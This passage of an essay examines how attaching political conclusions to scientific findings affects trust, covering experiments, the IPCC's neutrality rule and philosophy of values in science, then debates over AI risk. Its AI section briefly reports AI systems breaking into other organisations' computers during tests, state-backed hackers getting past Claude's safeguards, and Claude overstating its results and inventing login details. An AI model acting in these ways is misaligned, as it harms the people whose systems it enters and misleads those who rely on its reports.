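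However, endorsing a candidate may not reduce trust more overall than advocating an unpopular policy. In Zhang's experiment, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* is well informed by about 0.27 standard deviations on average across Biden and Trump supporters. Wilson lost the same amount by calling for compulsory flu shots, though the match is partly luck because the two studies measured different things. The loss in Zhang's experiment came entirely from one side, whereas political outlook did not explain the reactions to Wilson. Advocating an unpopular policy may therefore spread the loss of trust across many parts of the audience, while an endorsement concentrates it in one.

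The experiments suggest that a scientist can recommend a popular policy with little or no loss of trust. They therefore don't support the broad conclusion of *Science Shouldn't Be Political* (2026) that scientists should generally avoid political involvement. None of the experiments directly compared a policy recommendation with a party endorsement. Researchers could do so by having the same scientist present the same finding with a policy recommendation, a party endorsement, or neither.

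Such a test should also include other countries. The public samples in these studies were American, and the United States has two large parties whose supporters often dislike each other. In countries with six or seven parties and coalition governments, people may infer less about a scientist from the party he or she backs, or backing one party may put off everyone who votes for another.

### Trust in the journal and belief in the climate

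Alabrese and colleagues asked respondents how credible each scientist's research was, but in the main experiment the respondents saw none of the research and had to guess from the scientist's profile.

Zhang came closer to measuring acceptance of a finding. He showed all participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. He also reminded those who had read about the endorsement that the journal had backed Biden. He then asked whether they believed in human-caused climate change. Among Trump supporters, belief was 0.02 standard deviations lower in the endorsement group, well within the margin of error of about 0.11. The experiment could therefore have missed a small drop in belief, but probably not one anywhere near as large as the drop in trust.

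As with Young and de-Wit's newspaper, the change in credibility had no detectable effect on belief. But most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021, so one more statement from *Nature* was unlikely to move them, whatever they thought of the journal. A source's credibility should matter more for a new finding, such as how well a vaccine works against a variant that appeared that spring. On that topic, Zhang recorded only which articles people asked for, and many of the Trump supporters put off by the endorsement never saw what *Nature* reported.

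## Does it help to separate findings from values, or to state the values openly?

Trump supporters lost trust in *Nature* when they read that it had endorsed Joe Biden. To avoid this kind of loss, a scientist can keep her values out of her public statements and let others decide what to do about her findings, or she can state her values so that listeners can take them into account. Governments have built a large institution on the policy of keeping values out, although many philosophers think nobody can fully do it. Philosophers have viewed stating values openly more favorably, but experiments on it have given mixed results.

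### The IPCC's rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body with 195 member countries. It assesses published research but does none of its own, and outside experts and governments review its drafts. Under principles that the IPCC (1998) approved and has since amended, its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may discuss facts that bear on particular policies. The IPCC now calls its reports "neutral, policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

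A report can therefore say how far emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2 °C, but not that governments should make the cuts. In 2023 about 170 policymakers, practitioners and IPCC authors met in London to discuss how to make the reports more "actionable". The UK government's *IPCC AR7 idea generation workshop* defines actionable information as that which helps someone understand how to act, whereas prescriptive information tells them what they should do.

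The IPCC has had trouble keeping to this distinction. Its 2001 report included the "burning embers" diagram, whose colours deepened as rising temperatures made various impacts more serious. The scientists who drew it wanted governments to judge for themselves how much warming was dangerous. A US government reviewer objected that even implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought the diagram played down the danger. An American reviewer of the next version called the chapter far too normative, while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2 °C limit politicians were then discussing.

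Authors can also favour a policy through their choice of what to model. Many of the low-emission scenarios in the IPCC's 2013–14 report relied on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, which nobody had shown could work on the scale required. The IPCC did not tell any government to do this, but the method has since appeared in national plans. Caution can also mislead readers. The 2007 report left out some extreme and very uncertain projections of sea-level rise, which a city planning its coastal defences might have wanted to see.

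It is hard to say whether the IPCC's rule has made more people accept its findings. Americans have stayed divided over climate change throughout the IPCC's existence, but they might have been more divided if it had campaigned for a carbon tax. And like Darwin, the IPCC can't stop other people from attaching conclusions to its work. According to Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), the journalist Andrew Revkin had complained for years that campaigners and some climate scientists were "mashing up" the science with energy policies they had already chosen. Kahan's experiment partly supports his complaint, since Americans were more divided over a climate study after reading about emission limits than after reading about traffic lights.

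### Pielke's four roles

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke describes four roles scientists can choose, which he first set out in *The Honest Broker*. Suppose a river keeps flooding a town. A *pure scientist* studies the river and takes no interest in what the town does. A *science arbiter* answers the council's factual questions, such as how high the water would rise in a once-in-a-century flood. An *issue advocate* argues for one option, such as building a wall. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* explains the council's options, such as building a wall, raising the houses or buying out homes on the lowest streets, and the consequences of each.

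Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which someone argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A hydrologist does this when she tells the council that "the science says we need a wall." She has hidden a bridge premise, perhaps that keeping everyone in their homes is worth the money, so a resident who disagrees with that premise seems to be disputing the hydrology.

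He has accused the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A neutrality rule can make this worse if authors who favour a policy can only promote it through their choice of assumptions.

Honest brokers have to decide which options to list, and leaving one out can favor another. If a town is considering a flood wall, a broker who forgets to mention buying out the lowest streets has favored the wall. Pielke thinks committees do this job better than individuals, because no one person can see every side of a controversial issue. He also thinks the right role depends on the problem. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a meteorologist can tell people to get to the basement. On abortion, people disagree about the values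 that connect the facts to a policy, so more biology won't settle the matter.

### Rudner's objection

The *value-free ideal* is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis, though they may affect which questions scientists study and what society does with the answers. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't meet this ideal. They never prove a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, they should require stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

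Suppose that destroying a safe batch of the drug would cost £1 million, and selling a toxic one would do £99 million of harm. If the probability that the batch is toxic is p, selling it does an average of £99 million × p of harm, and destroying it wastes an average of £1 million × (1 − p). Selling is better only if p is below 1%. If scrapping a good batch of buckles and selling a bad one would each cost £1,000, selling is better as long as the probability that the batch is bad is below 50%. An inspector who finds a 5% chance that each batch is bad should sell the buckles and destroy the drug, even though she is equally sure about both.

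Heather Douglas, who has done much to revive the argument, holds that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error when they decide how much evidence to require. According to Stamenkovic (2024), a survey and critique of the debate, philosophy of science has clearly moved towards giving values a larger role, though Sven Ove Hansson and Gregor Betz are among those who resist this.

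Richard Jeffrey gave the classic defence of the value-free ideal in 1956. He argued that the inspector doesn't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. She can report a 5% chance of toxicity and let the company decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting 5% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so she still has to decide whether her evidence for that number is good enough.

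Betz answers that scientists can hedge in other ways, by giving a range or stating an assumption. For example, they might say that if people without symptoms respond to a vaccine as people with symptoms do, the vaccine reduces silent infections. He thinks that with enough hedging, a claim becomes as certain as the claim that coal burns, and then nobody needs to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. His example is the IPCC's careful statements of uncertainty. Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims for its readers, and that Rudner's objection applies to its work.

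Hedging also has a drawback, because a forecast of between zero and ten degrees of warming is very safe but nearly useless. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes the middle position that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's version of the ideal when their choice of methods adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or twist the numbers. These conditions probably hold for a lot of routine testing, but not for much of climate policy.

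Even if Rudner is right, scientists can separate findings from attached conclusions. The drug inspector made a value judgment when she set her threshold at 1%, but she hasn't told anyone how to vote on drug regulation. She can't honestly assure the public, though, that no values went into her verdict. Someone who believes that assurance and later learns about the threshold may well feel cheated.

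In *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, Elliott and Resnik (2014) recommend that scientists declare their values rather than try to separate them from their findings. They were responding to a dispute over how the European Commission should regulate chemicals that interfere with hormones. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, recounts that eighteen scientists attacked the reasoning in a Commission report and more than 70 others replied, some of whom wanted a clearer line between science and policy. Elliott and Resnik thought both sides had to make value judgements about how much evidence to require, and would do better to say so.

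### Dr Spence states his priorities

Scientists who declare their values might gain trust if listeners appreciate honesty. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Values in environmental research* with a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, who studied bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. In the first experiment, 494 American adults each saw the last slide of a talk by Spence, which concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. On some slides Spence also declared that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, and on others he declared no values.

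Trust in Spence fell by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when he said he prioritized growth, and by 0.46 when he said he prioritized public health. Participants trusted him 1.33 points more when he found that BPA was harmful, a larger effect than that of either statement. The table shows how each statement changed trust among participants with different priorities. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

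| Participant's own priority | Spence's conclusion | Spence declares for growth | Spence declares for health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | No harm | −1.01* | −0.47 |
| Growth | Harm | +0.10 | −0.42 |
| Health | No harm | −1.64* | −0.19 |
| Health | Harm | −0.67* | −0.92* |

No group trusted Spence significantly more for declaring his values, even when the group shared those values. Participants who put health first trusted him less for declaring the same priority when he found harm, but hardly less when he found no harm. We would expect this if people trust a speaker more when the result goes against his leanings. But they also trusted a pro-growth Spence less when he found harm, which doesn't fit that explanation.

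In the second experiment, with 482 adults, Spence recommended either stricter or looser regulation of BPA. When Spence stated a commitment to economic growth, trust fell by 1.05 points, while stating a commitment to health made no clear difference overall. People may mind values less in a policy recommendation because they expect them there. But some subgroups in these experiments had fewer than 100 people, and Elliott and colleagues described their results as exploratory.

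In October 2021, Hicks and Lobato repeated the first experiment with 988 Americans, using the same slides and a standard questionnaire on how trustworthy an expert seems. Spence again scored higher when he found harm, with 5.47 out of 7 against 4.48. But declaring values lowered his score by only 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04), compared with 0.52 when they analysed the original data the same way. Chance would not easily explain this difference. Hicks and Lobato suggest that Americans had got used to scientists talking about public health during the pandemic. The different questionnaire and pool of volunteers might also have contributed.

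They also found no sign that participants trusted Spence more when he shared their values. The estimate was 0.10, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.36, and they found no clear effect when they applied their method to the original data. This test was weaker than it should have been because they forgot to ask participants about their own priorities and had to go back to them weeks or months later, when 15% didn't answer.

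However, the average of −0.12 combines two very different effects. Spence scored about 0.65 points higher when he declared health his priority than when he declared growth his priority. Compared with saying nothing, declaring for growth lowered his score by roughly 0.4 points, and declaring for health raised it by roughly 0.2. So the general penalty for openness failed to replicate, but the penalty for prioritising growth seems to have replicated. Listeners reacted more to what Spence valued than to his openness about it, much as people reacted to the particular policies Dr Wilson recommended. The sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and a more conservative sample might have penalised the growth priority less.

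Neither experiment asked whether participants believed that BPA was harmful, so we can't tell whether a declaration changed acceptance of the finding.

Scientists can also reveal their values by explaining why they do their work. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Sharing stories about personal values builds trust and interest in science* recommends this, on the grounds that people want more from a scientist than competence. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, American adults read a medical scientist's account of why they were developing AI for diagnosis. Readers who thought the scientist meant well identified with the scientist more, and those who identified more held beliefs closer to the story's. These are correlations, and readers who already liked the idea of AI diagnosis might have warmed to the scientist because of it. The value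 in the story, wanting to help patients, is also much less divisive than putting growth first.

Admitting the limits of one's knowledge may be safer than declaring political priorities. In three experiments by another team, people believed a scientist's research more when the scientist was described as intellectually humble than when the scientist was described as lacking humility. Some of that difference may come from a dislike of arrogance rather than a benefit of humility.

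### Informing and persuading

The BPA slides didn't tell participants what sort of speaker to expect. In the first study of *Communicating climate science*, Rabinovich, Morton and Birney told 57 people either that climate scientists aim to inform the public or that they aim to persuade it to act. Those who expected scientists to inform trusted them more and were more willing to behave in environmentally friendly ways.

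The second study, the experiment mentioned earlier, had 114 participants and added a text to read. NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, a summary from an association of environmental educators, describes the text's two versions. The first was a plain list of facts about climate change, and the second preceded each of the same facts with a "fiction" that it refuted. People trusted scientists more when the message matched the motive they expected, so the second, argumentative version did worse with readers who had expected plain information.

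Both studies were small, with fewer than 30 people in each group if the groups were equal, and neither text recommended a policy. But the results suggest that scientists could prepare their audience by saying at the start whether they will explain the evidence or argue for something, and then doing what they said. Those who say they will only inform and then slip in an argument, whom Pielke would call stealth advocates, would probably do worst.

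### Where climate scientists draw the line

*Advocacy* interviewed 27 scientists in the United States and 20 in Britain between April and August 2018. They worried mainly that advocacy might bias research, or make colleagues suspect bias, and that it might tempt scientists to use their authority on subjects they don't understand. Their main reasons to speak up were to defend science against people who misuse it and to warn the public of danger. Many found both the worries and the reasons compelling.

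Several interviewees rejected the word "should". As one put it, "We can't get 'should' from 'is'." But the same group strongly supported "science-based policy", a phrase that can easily imply a "should". Interviewees described a scientist who presents her results to officials without recommending anything. When the officials don't act, she concludes that they haven't understood and explains the results again. They may have understood but judged the merits of acting differently. She has attached a conclusion to her finding without noticing, because the bridge premise is so obvious to her that she doesn't see it as a premise.

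Others thought scientists should comment only within their expertise, but they couldn't agree on how far into a neighbouring field a scientist may go. Some had tried to make clear that they were speaking as citizens, but found that audiences still saw them as scientists.

The interviewees often feared the judgement of other scientists. Younger ones wanted to speak out more but were afraid for their careers, and some planned to wait until they were established. Scientists who believe they are keeping quiet to protect the public's trust may therefore be doing so to protect their jobs.

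One interviewee had kept out of policy arguments, but people still accused him or her of advocating for the other side. The interviewers recruited partly through personal referrals, so the study can't show how common any of these views are among climate scientists.

### May a scientist leave out what she believes?

Suppose a climate scientist thinks her country should close its coal plants, but expects part of her audience to start doubting her temperature records if she says so. She gives her talk, answers questions about the records and never mentions coal. She hasn't said anything false, and no speaker can list everything she believes. Her silence is especially easy to defend if the case for closing the plants depends on electricity prices and mining jobs, which she has never studied.

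Stephen John argues more generally against full openness. He thinks many people wrongly believe that proper scientists never let values influence how they handle evidence. If these people see how scientists really work, they may distrust them for doing what good scientists do. In 2009 hackers released more than a thousand emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Later inquiries found no fabricated data, but the scientists' private discussions looked damning to readers with an idealized view of science. John sees no general duty to be open if more openness leads people to reject claims that deserve belief.

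His argument depends on a prediction about how people react, and the BPA experiments tested a similar prediction. The original results support his, while the replication suggests that people don't mind every disclosure. Climate science is also much more contested than BPA, so he could still be right about climate science. But his argument is strongest as a reason to withhold the messy details of how scientists reach a finding. It is a weaker reason for a scientist to hide her view on coal, because people can understand that she wants the plants closed without knowing how science works.

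The interviewees argued for candour by comparing themselves to doctors. One said that keeping quiet about the climate would be like a doctor not telling a patient that he has cancer, or that he may have it and should stop smoking. The cancer diagnosis is a finding, and a doctor who hid it would wrong the patient badly. The advice to stop smoking is an attached conclusion, though a safe one, because nearly every patient wants to live. Closing coal plants is further from the finding, and people who want to keep their jobs at the plants don't share the value premise that links the finding to the policy. So the comparison shows that scientists must report alarming results, including ones they fear the public will misuse, but not that they must announce their politics.

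A better argument for candour is that when advocates hide their political conclusions, neutral scientists become less persuasive too, although they have hidden nothing. In the earlier example of neutral scientists and advocates, a report without a political conclusion raised belief in the finding from 0.5 to 0.83, because most of the scientists who left the conclusion out were neutral. If every advocate also leaves it out, listeners who realise this can no longer take the omission as evidence that a scientist is neutral, so the same report raises belief only to 0.79.

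Concealment can also fail. Suppose our scientist would lose 5 points of trust by being open about coal, but 20 if she hid her view and a journalist discovered it. Hiding it would be better only if the chance of discovery were below one in four. These numbers are invented, but scientists sign petitions, send emails and talk to colleagues, so the chance may be higher than that for anyone well known. One interviewee asked, of a scientist who withheld important knowledge, "what are people gonna think afterwards?" In Zhang's experiment, the Trump supporters who had least expected *Nature*'s endorsement lost the most trust in the journal, which suggests that surprise may add to the loss.

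She can reduce that risk by briefly saying that she is leaving her conclusion out, for example, "I have views on energy policy, but I keep them out of these talks." The audience then knows that she has views she isn't sharing, and a journalist has little to expose. If someone asks for her opinion, she can decline to give it or give it and label it as opinion, but she can't say that she has none. Researchers could test this approach by telling three groups that she supports closing the plants. One group would learn this during the talk, one afterwards with no warning, and one afterwards, having heard her say at the start that she was holding her views back. Researchers should then ask each group whether it believes the temperature records, as well as whether it likes her.

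## Which conclusions have been attached to findings about AI risk, and how were they received?

Many findings about AI risk come from the companies that build AI systems, so listeners may wonder what a company stands to gain even when it recommends nothing. The climate scientist who kept quiet about coal had an advantage here, because she sold neither coal nor anything that competes with it.

Suppose a company reports that one of its AI systems broke into a stranger's computers, and adds that governments should license AI developers. A critic could say that the break-in didn't happen as described, that one break-in doesn't justify licences, or that the company wants licences because smaller rivals couldn't afford them. Only the first objection is directly about the finding, though a doubtful motive is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully.

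Most of the people who argued about the cases below were researchers, executives, politicians and columnists. Their arguments show what they objected to, but not whether the wider public stopped believing the findings.

### The philosophy behind the worry

The oldest of these disputes concerns the claim that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, which is more a forecast than a finding. Some of its best-known proponents belong to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them also accept *longtermism*, which the philosopher William MacAskill defines as the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority.

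Longtermism can change which problem seems more urgent. In *“Long-termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living should be indifferent, but a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, because the war would also stop future generations from being born.

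Alexander thought such choices almost never arise in practice. He cited an estimate of a 50% chance that AI would transform the world by 2052, and pointed out that uncontrolled AI might therefore kill his readers and everyone they knew. He thought philosophers who are longtermists should say so, but when talking to everyone else he preferred to discuss the danger itself. People who objected would then dispute whether we are likely to die soon, instead of whether we can predict our effect on the year 30,000.

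Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, had made a similar argument two months earlier in *Post 45* (Nanda, 2022). He did not consider himself a longtermist and gave more weight to people alive now. He thought it was enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime. He wrote that each extra claim in an argument is another point at which the speaker can lose people. The commentator Matthew Yglesias also argued, in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that existential risk seems important without any grand philosophy.

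Whether the case for concern about AI risk needs longtermism depends on the probability of catastrophe, which sceptics dispute. A 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people amounts to an average loss of 80 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. If the chance were one in ten million, the average loss would be 800 lives, and a person would need to care a great deal about future generations to prioritise AI risk over malaria.

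MacAskill replied under Alexander's post that it wasn't obvious which message the public liked better, and that many people hated the idea of AI risk, which they associated with "tech bros" or doomsday cults. He mainly wanted to keep the philosophy because he worried that people recruited only by the danger might later want to build AI faster. Someone who cares about the present generation might decide that AI offers it so much, perhaps even immortality, that a small risk of extinction is worth taking. This is a good argument for discussing values when deciding how fast to develop AI, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the forecast.

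*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists name AI as the leading threat to humanity's survival this century, so doubts about the arguments for AI risk could weaken the case for longtermism. A committed longtermist therefore has some reason to want that forecast to be true, or at least to be slow to give it up.

### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

In 2024 Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published the best-known attack on this philosophy. They grouped transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), effective altruism, longtermism and four related outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these outlooks descend from the eugenics movement and drive the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks.

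Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarizes a paper by Gebru and Torres. According to the summary, they studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and the history of eugenics. They quoted prejudiced statements by prominent members and found that the groups overlapped heavily. A page of the same title from DAIR, Gebru's research institute, also charges that people building AGI use talk of "safety" to evade accountability for harm their systems already do.

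Most of this criticism attacks motives and origins. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how some researchers in AI ethics use the same history to deny that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is legitimate. But an idea's origins can't show that it is false, as Edward Wilson's critics also found with kin selection. The overlap between the groups is more relevant. If twenty researchers learned a forecast from the same books and depend on the same few donors, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had each reached it separately.

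Gebru and Torres also made an argument that doesn't depend on history and that people who fear extinction could fully accept. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they say that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific use, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replied to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk magazine. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders notice unstated assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both expect AI to shape humanity's future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven outlooks as holding all of them, when many people worry about AI without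 being transhumanists.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Someone who believes that AI might wipe us out in thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, regardless of their views on future generations. That is mostly right, although values still affect how much present benefit people would give up to reduce the danger. Torres rejects longtermism but, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is a stricter policy than many longtermists want.

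### Twenty-two words

Public statements about AI risk that leave out philosophy can still call for a policy, and two from 2023 differed on whether to do so. In March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute also published separate policy recommendations.

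On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no law or pause. They were still recommending a priority rather than just reporting a finding, and they cited no evidence. But their value premise was hardly controversial, since nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction.

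In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and how to prevent them. He said a list of thirty interventions would have diluted the message. The preamble to the center's statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help.

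The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk attracted people who had not signed the March letter calling for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, lists several of them, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a historic coalition, which included lawyers, philosophers and pandemic scientists. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the March letter, were not among them.

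This is some evidence that a policy demand drives away people who accept the warning. However, the two statements had different organisers, and circumstances had changed between them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, signed only the second, but he had left Google in the meantime so that he could speak freely. Executives, unlike members of the public, also had an obvious reason to avoid a pause on their own products.

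The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI named no policy, but critics still questioned the signatories' motives. Meyer wrote that the lack of detail made the technology sound powerful without limiting what the companies could do next. On the same day, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The signatories' views on policy were also easy to find, since Altman had just asked the Senate for regulation, and he and two colleagues had proposed an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

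Many critics disputed the attention given to the risk more than the risk itself. The linguist Emily Bender said people should worry about the harm that corporations were already doing in the name of AI. A *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Because this objection was to the subject, it applied equally to both statements, and leaving out the call for a pause didn't address it.

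*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in reply that we should care about both present and future risks, since good regulation has to deal with both. The environmentalist Bill McKibben seems to have agreed. He signed even though AI might take attention away from the climate, and told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings but still hoped people would tackle one of these problems in time. Doomsday talk may well distract people, but that isn't evidence that the danger is small.

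People may also sign such letters for different reasons than readers assume. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper that had not been peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the pause letter. *Wired* reported that relatively few of them were mainly worried about AI destroying humanity. People who disagree about a finding can still support the same policy.

### Spies, and the charge of regulatory capture

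In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. It advised security teams to use AI for defence.

Other people attached the political conclusion. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, said the country urgently had to make AI regulation a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him and using dubious studies to get open-source AI regulated out of existence.

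*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. A company can attempt this by asking for rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. If compliance cost every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay, while a start-up might close. Developers who let anyone download their models have a particular reason to worry, since they can't monitor how people use a downloaded model or cut off a spy's access to it. A rule that required such monitoring would amount to a ban on open models.

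Whether a law would have this effect depends on what it requires and whom it exempts, which nobody can learn from Anthropic's report. LeCun had an interest of his own, because his employer released downloadable models.

Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the hacking campaign, such as the internet addresses and malicious files the attackers used. Companies that report such campaigns usually publish these traces so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. Without them, outsiders couldn't check how much of the work the AI had done, or the company's basis for blaming China.

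Anthropic could have satisfied these researchers by publishing the traces, but LeCun could still have accused it of wanting to hurt its rivals. A promise never to lobby again would have given the researchers nothing to check. LeCun's phrase "dubious studies" combined the two complaints, which makes it easy to assume that evidence for one is evidence for the other.

Anthropic had mixed interests in publishing the report, which showed that its product was powerful but also that spies had got past its safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes overstated its results and invented login details that didn't work, which a company trying only to frighten senators would probably have left out. Suspicion of Anthropic, as of any advocate, makes its report weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the attack never happened.

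### A call to slow down

In July 2026, AI industry employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed it with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". By then, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Amodei cited one of these incidents and AI's growing ability to improve itself.

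He concluded that companies must slow down improvements in their models' capabilities. According to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026), he proposed three steps: independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between the leading companies, and international cooperation. He said he wasn't asking anyone to halt training.

The break-ins justify this conclusion only if the companies can't make their systems safe at the present speed, they would use the extra time well, and less careful competitors wouldn't catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says the break-ins could reflect either a technology that nobody can control or ordinary negligence. He considers the difference irrelevant to his own argument, but it matters to Amodei's, because stricter security or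 heavy fines might fix negligence without slowing anything down.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too. President Trump rejected the idea within hours. He told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen", and that America had to keep its lead over China. On the Monday, he wrote that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*). Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as his third rejection of AI safety regulation in three days.

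Trump attacked Amodei's forecast, the conclusion he drew from it and his motive, but gave hardly any argument against the forecast. His point about China is a reason to reject a slowdown, but it has no bearing on whether AI agents can escape control. This looks like solution aversion, though he might have dismissed the danger whatever remedy Amodei had proposed.

China's government objected to a different part of the essay, Amodei's call to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI technology. The foreign ministry rejected attempts to curb the country's development, and the state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of a Cold War mentality. Neither disputed the break-ins in the reported remarks. Amodei had called for international cooperation and also for restrictions on one of the countries that would have to cooperate, which gave China a reason to oppose him even if it shared his fears.

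Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, questioned the motives of those pushing for pacing, but he also warned that current AI models can favour attackers over defenders. He accepted much of what they said despite distrusting them, perhaps because his company sees attacks itself and doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's word, though it also sells protection against those attacks.

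The same combination appears in The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column in a conservative outlet. It accepts that AI poses real risks but argues that limits on development could protect established companies, which can absorb compliance costs more easily than newcomers. This is the charge of regulatory capture again, and it is a fair question about the details of any rule. The charge applies less well to the first of Amodei's steps, because letting outsiders inspect Anthropic doesn't obviously hurt a start-up unless every company has to do the same.

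The column also brings up Amodei's record. In 2019, when he was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. The column notes that GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization", but OpenAI had never predicted that it would. A false alarm about spam should make people somewhat more doubtful of his next warning. But it gives them little reason to doubt reports of break-ins that have already happened, because those reports aren't forecasts.

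Alberto found readings of the essay that ranged from a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock market launch to a proposal that didn't go nearly far enough. He chose to take Amodei at his word, reasoning that one can find weaknesses in the argument without doubting Amodei's sincerity. That seems sensible, since people can ask whether a slowdown would work without knowing Amodei's motives, which nobody can inspect.

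Independent evaluators could help regardless of what happens to the rest of the plan. If they confirmed a dangerous result, listeners would no longer have to rely on a company that might profit from the alarm. The evaluators would need to be free to publish results the company disliked, and ideally someone other than the company would pay them.

### A workspace and a mind

Some conclusions attached to AI research concern the nature of the systems rather than government policy. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a "global workspace" in language models, a term from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a limited workspace that makes it available to all of them.

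A finding about a workspace in a language model describes how information moves inside the model. To conclude that the model is conscious, a reader would have to assume that Baars's theory is right about people, that the structure in the model is the kind of workspace he meant, and that such a workspace produces consciousness in a computer as well as in a brain. Someone who treats these assumptions as independent and gives each a 50% chance should give all three being true only about a 12% chance, even if she is certain the finding is correct.

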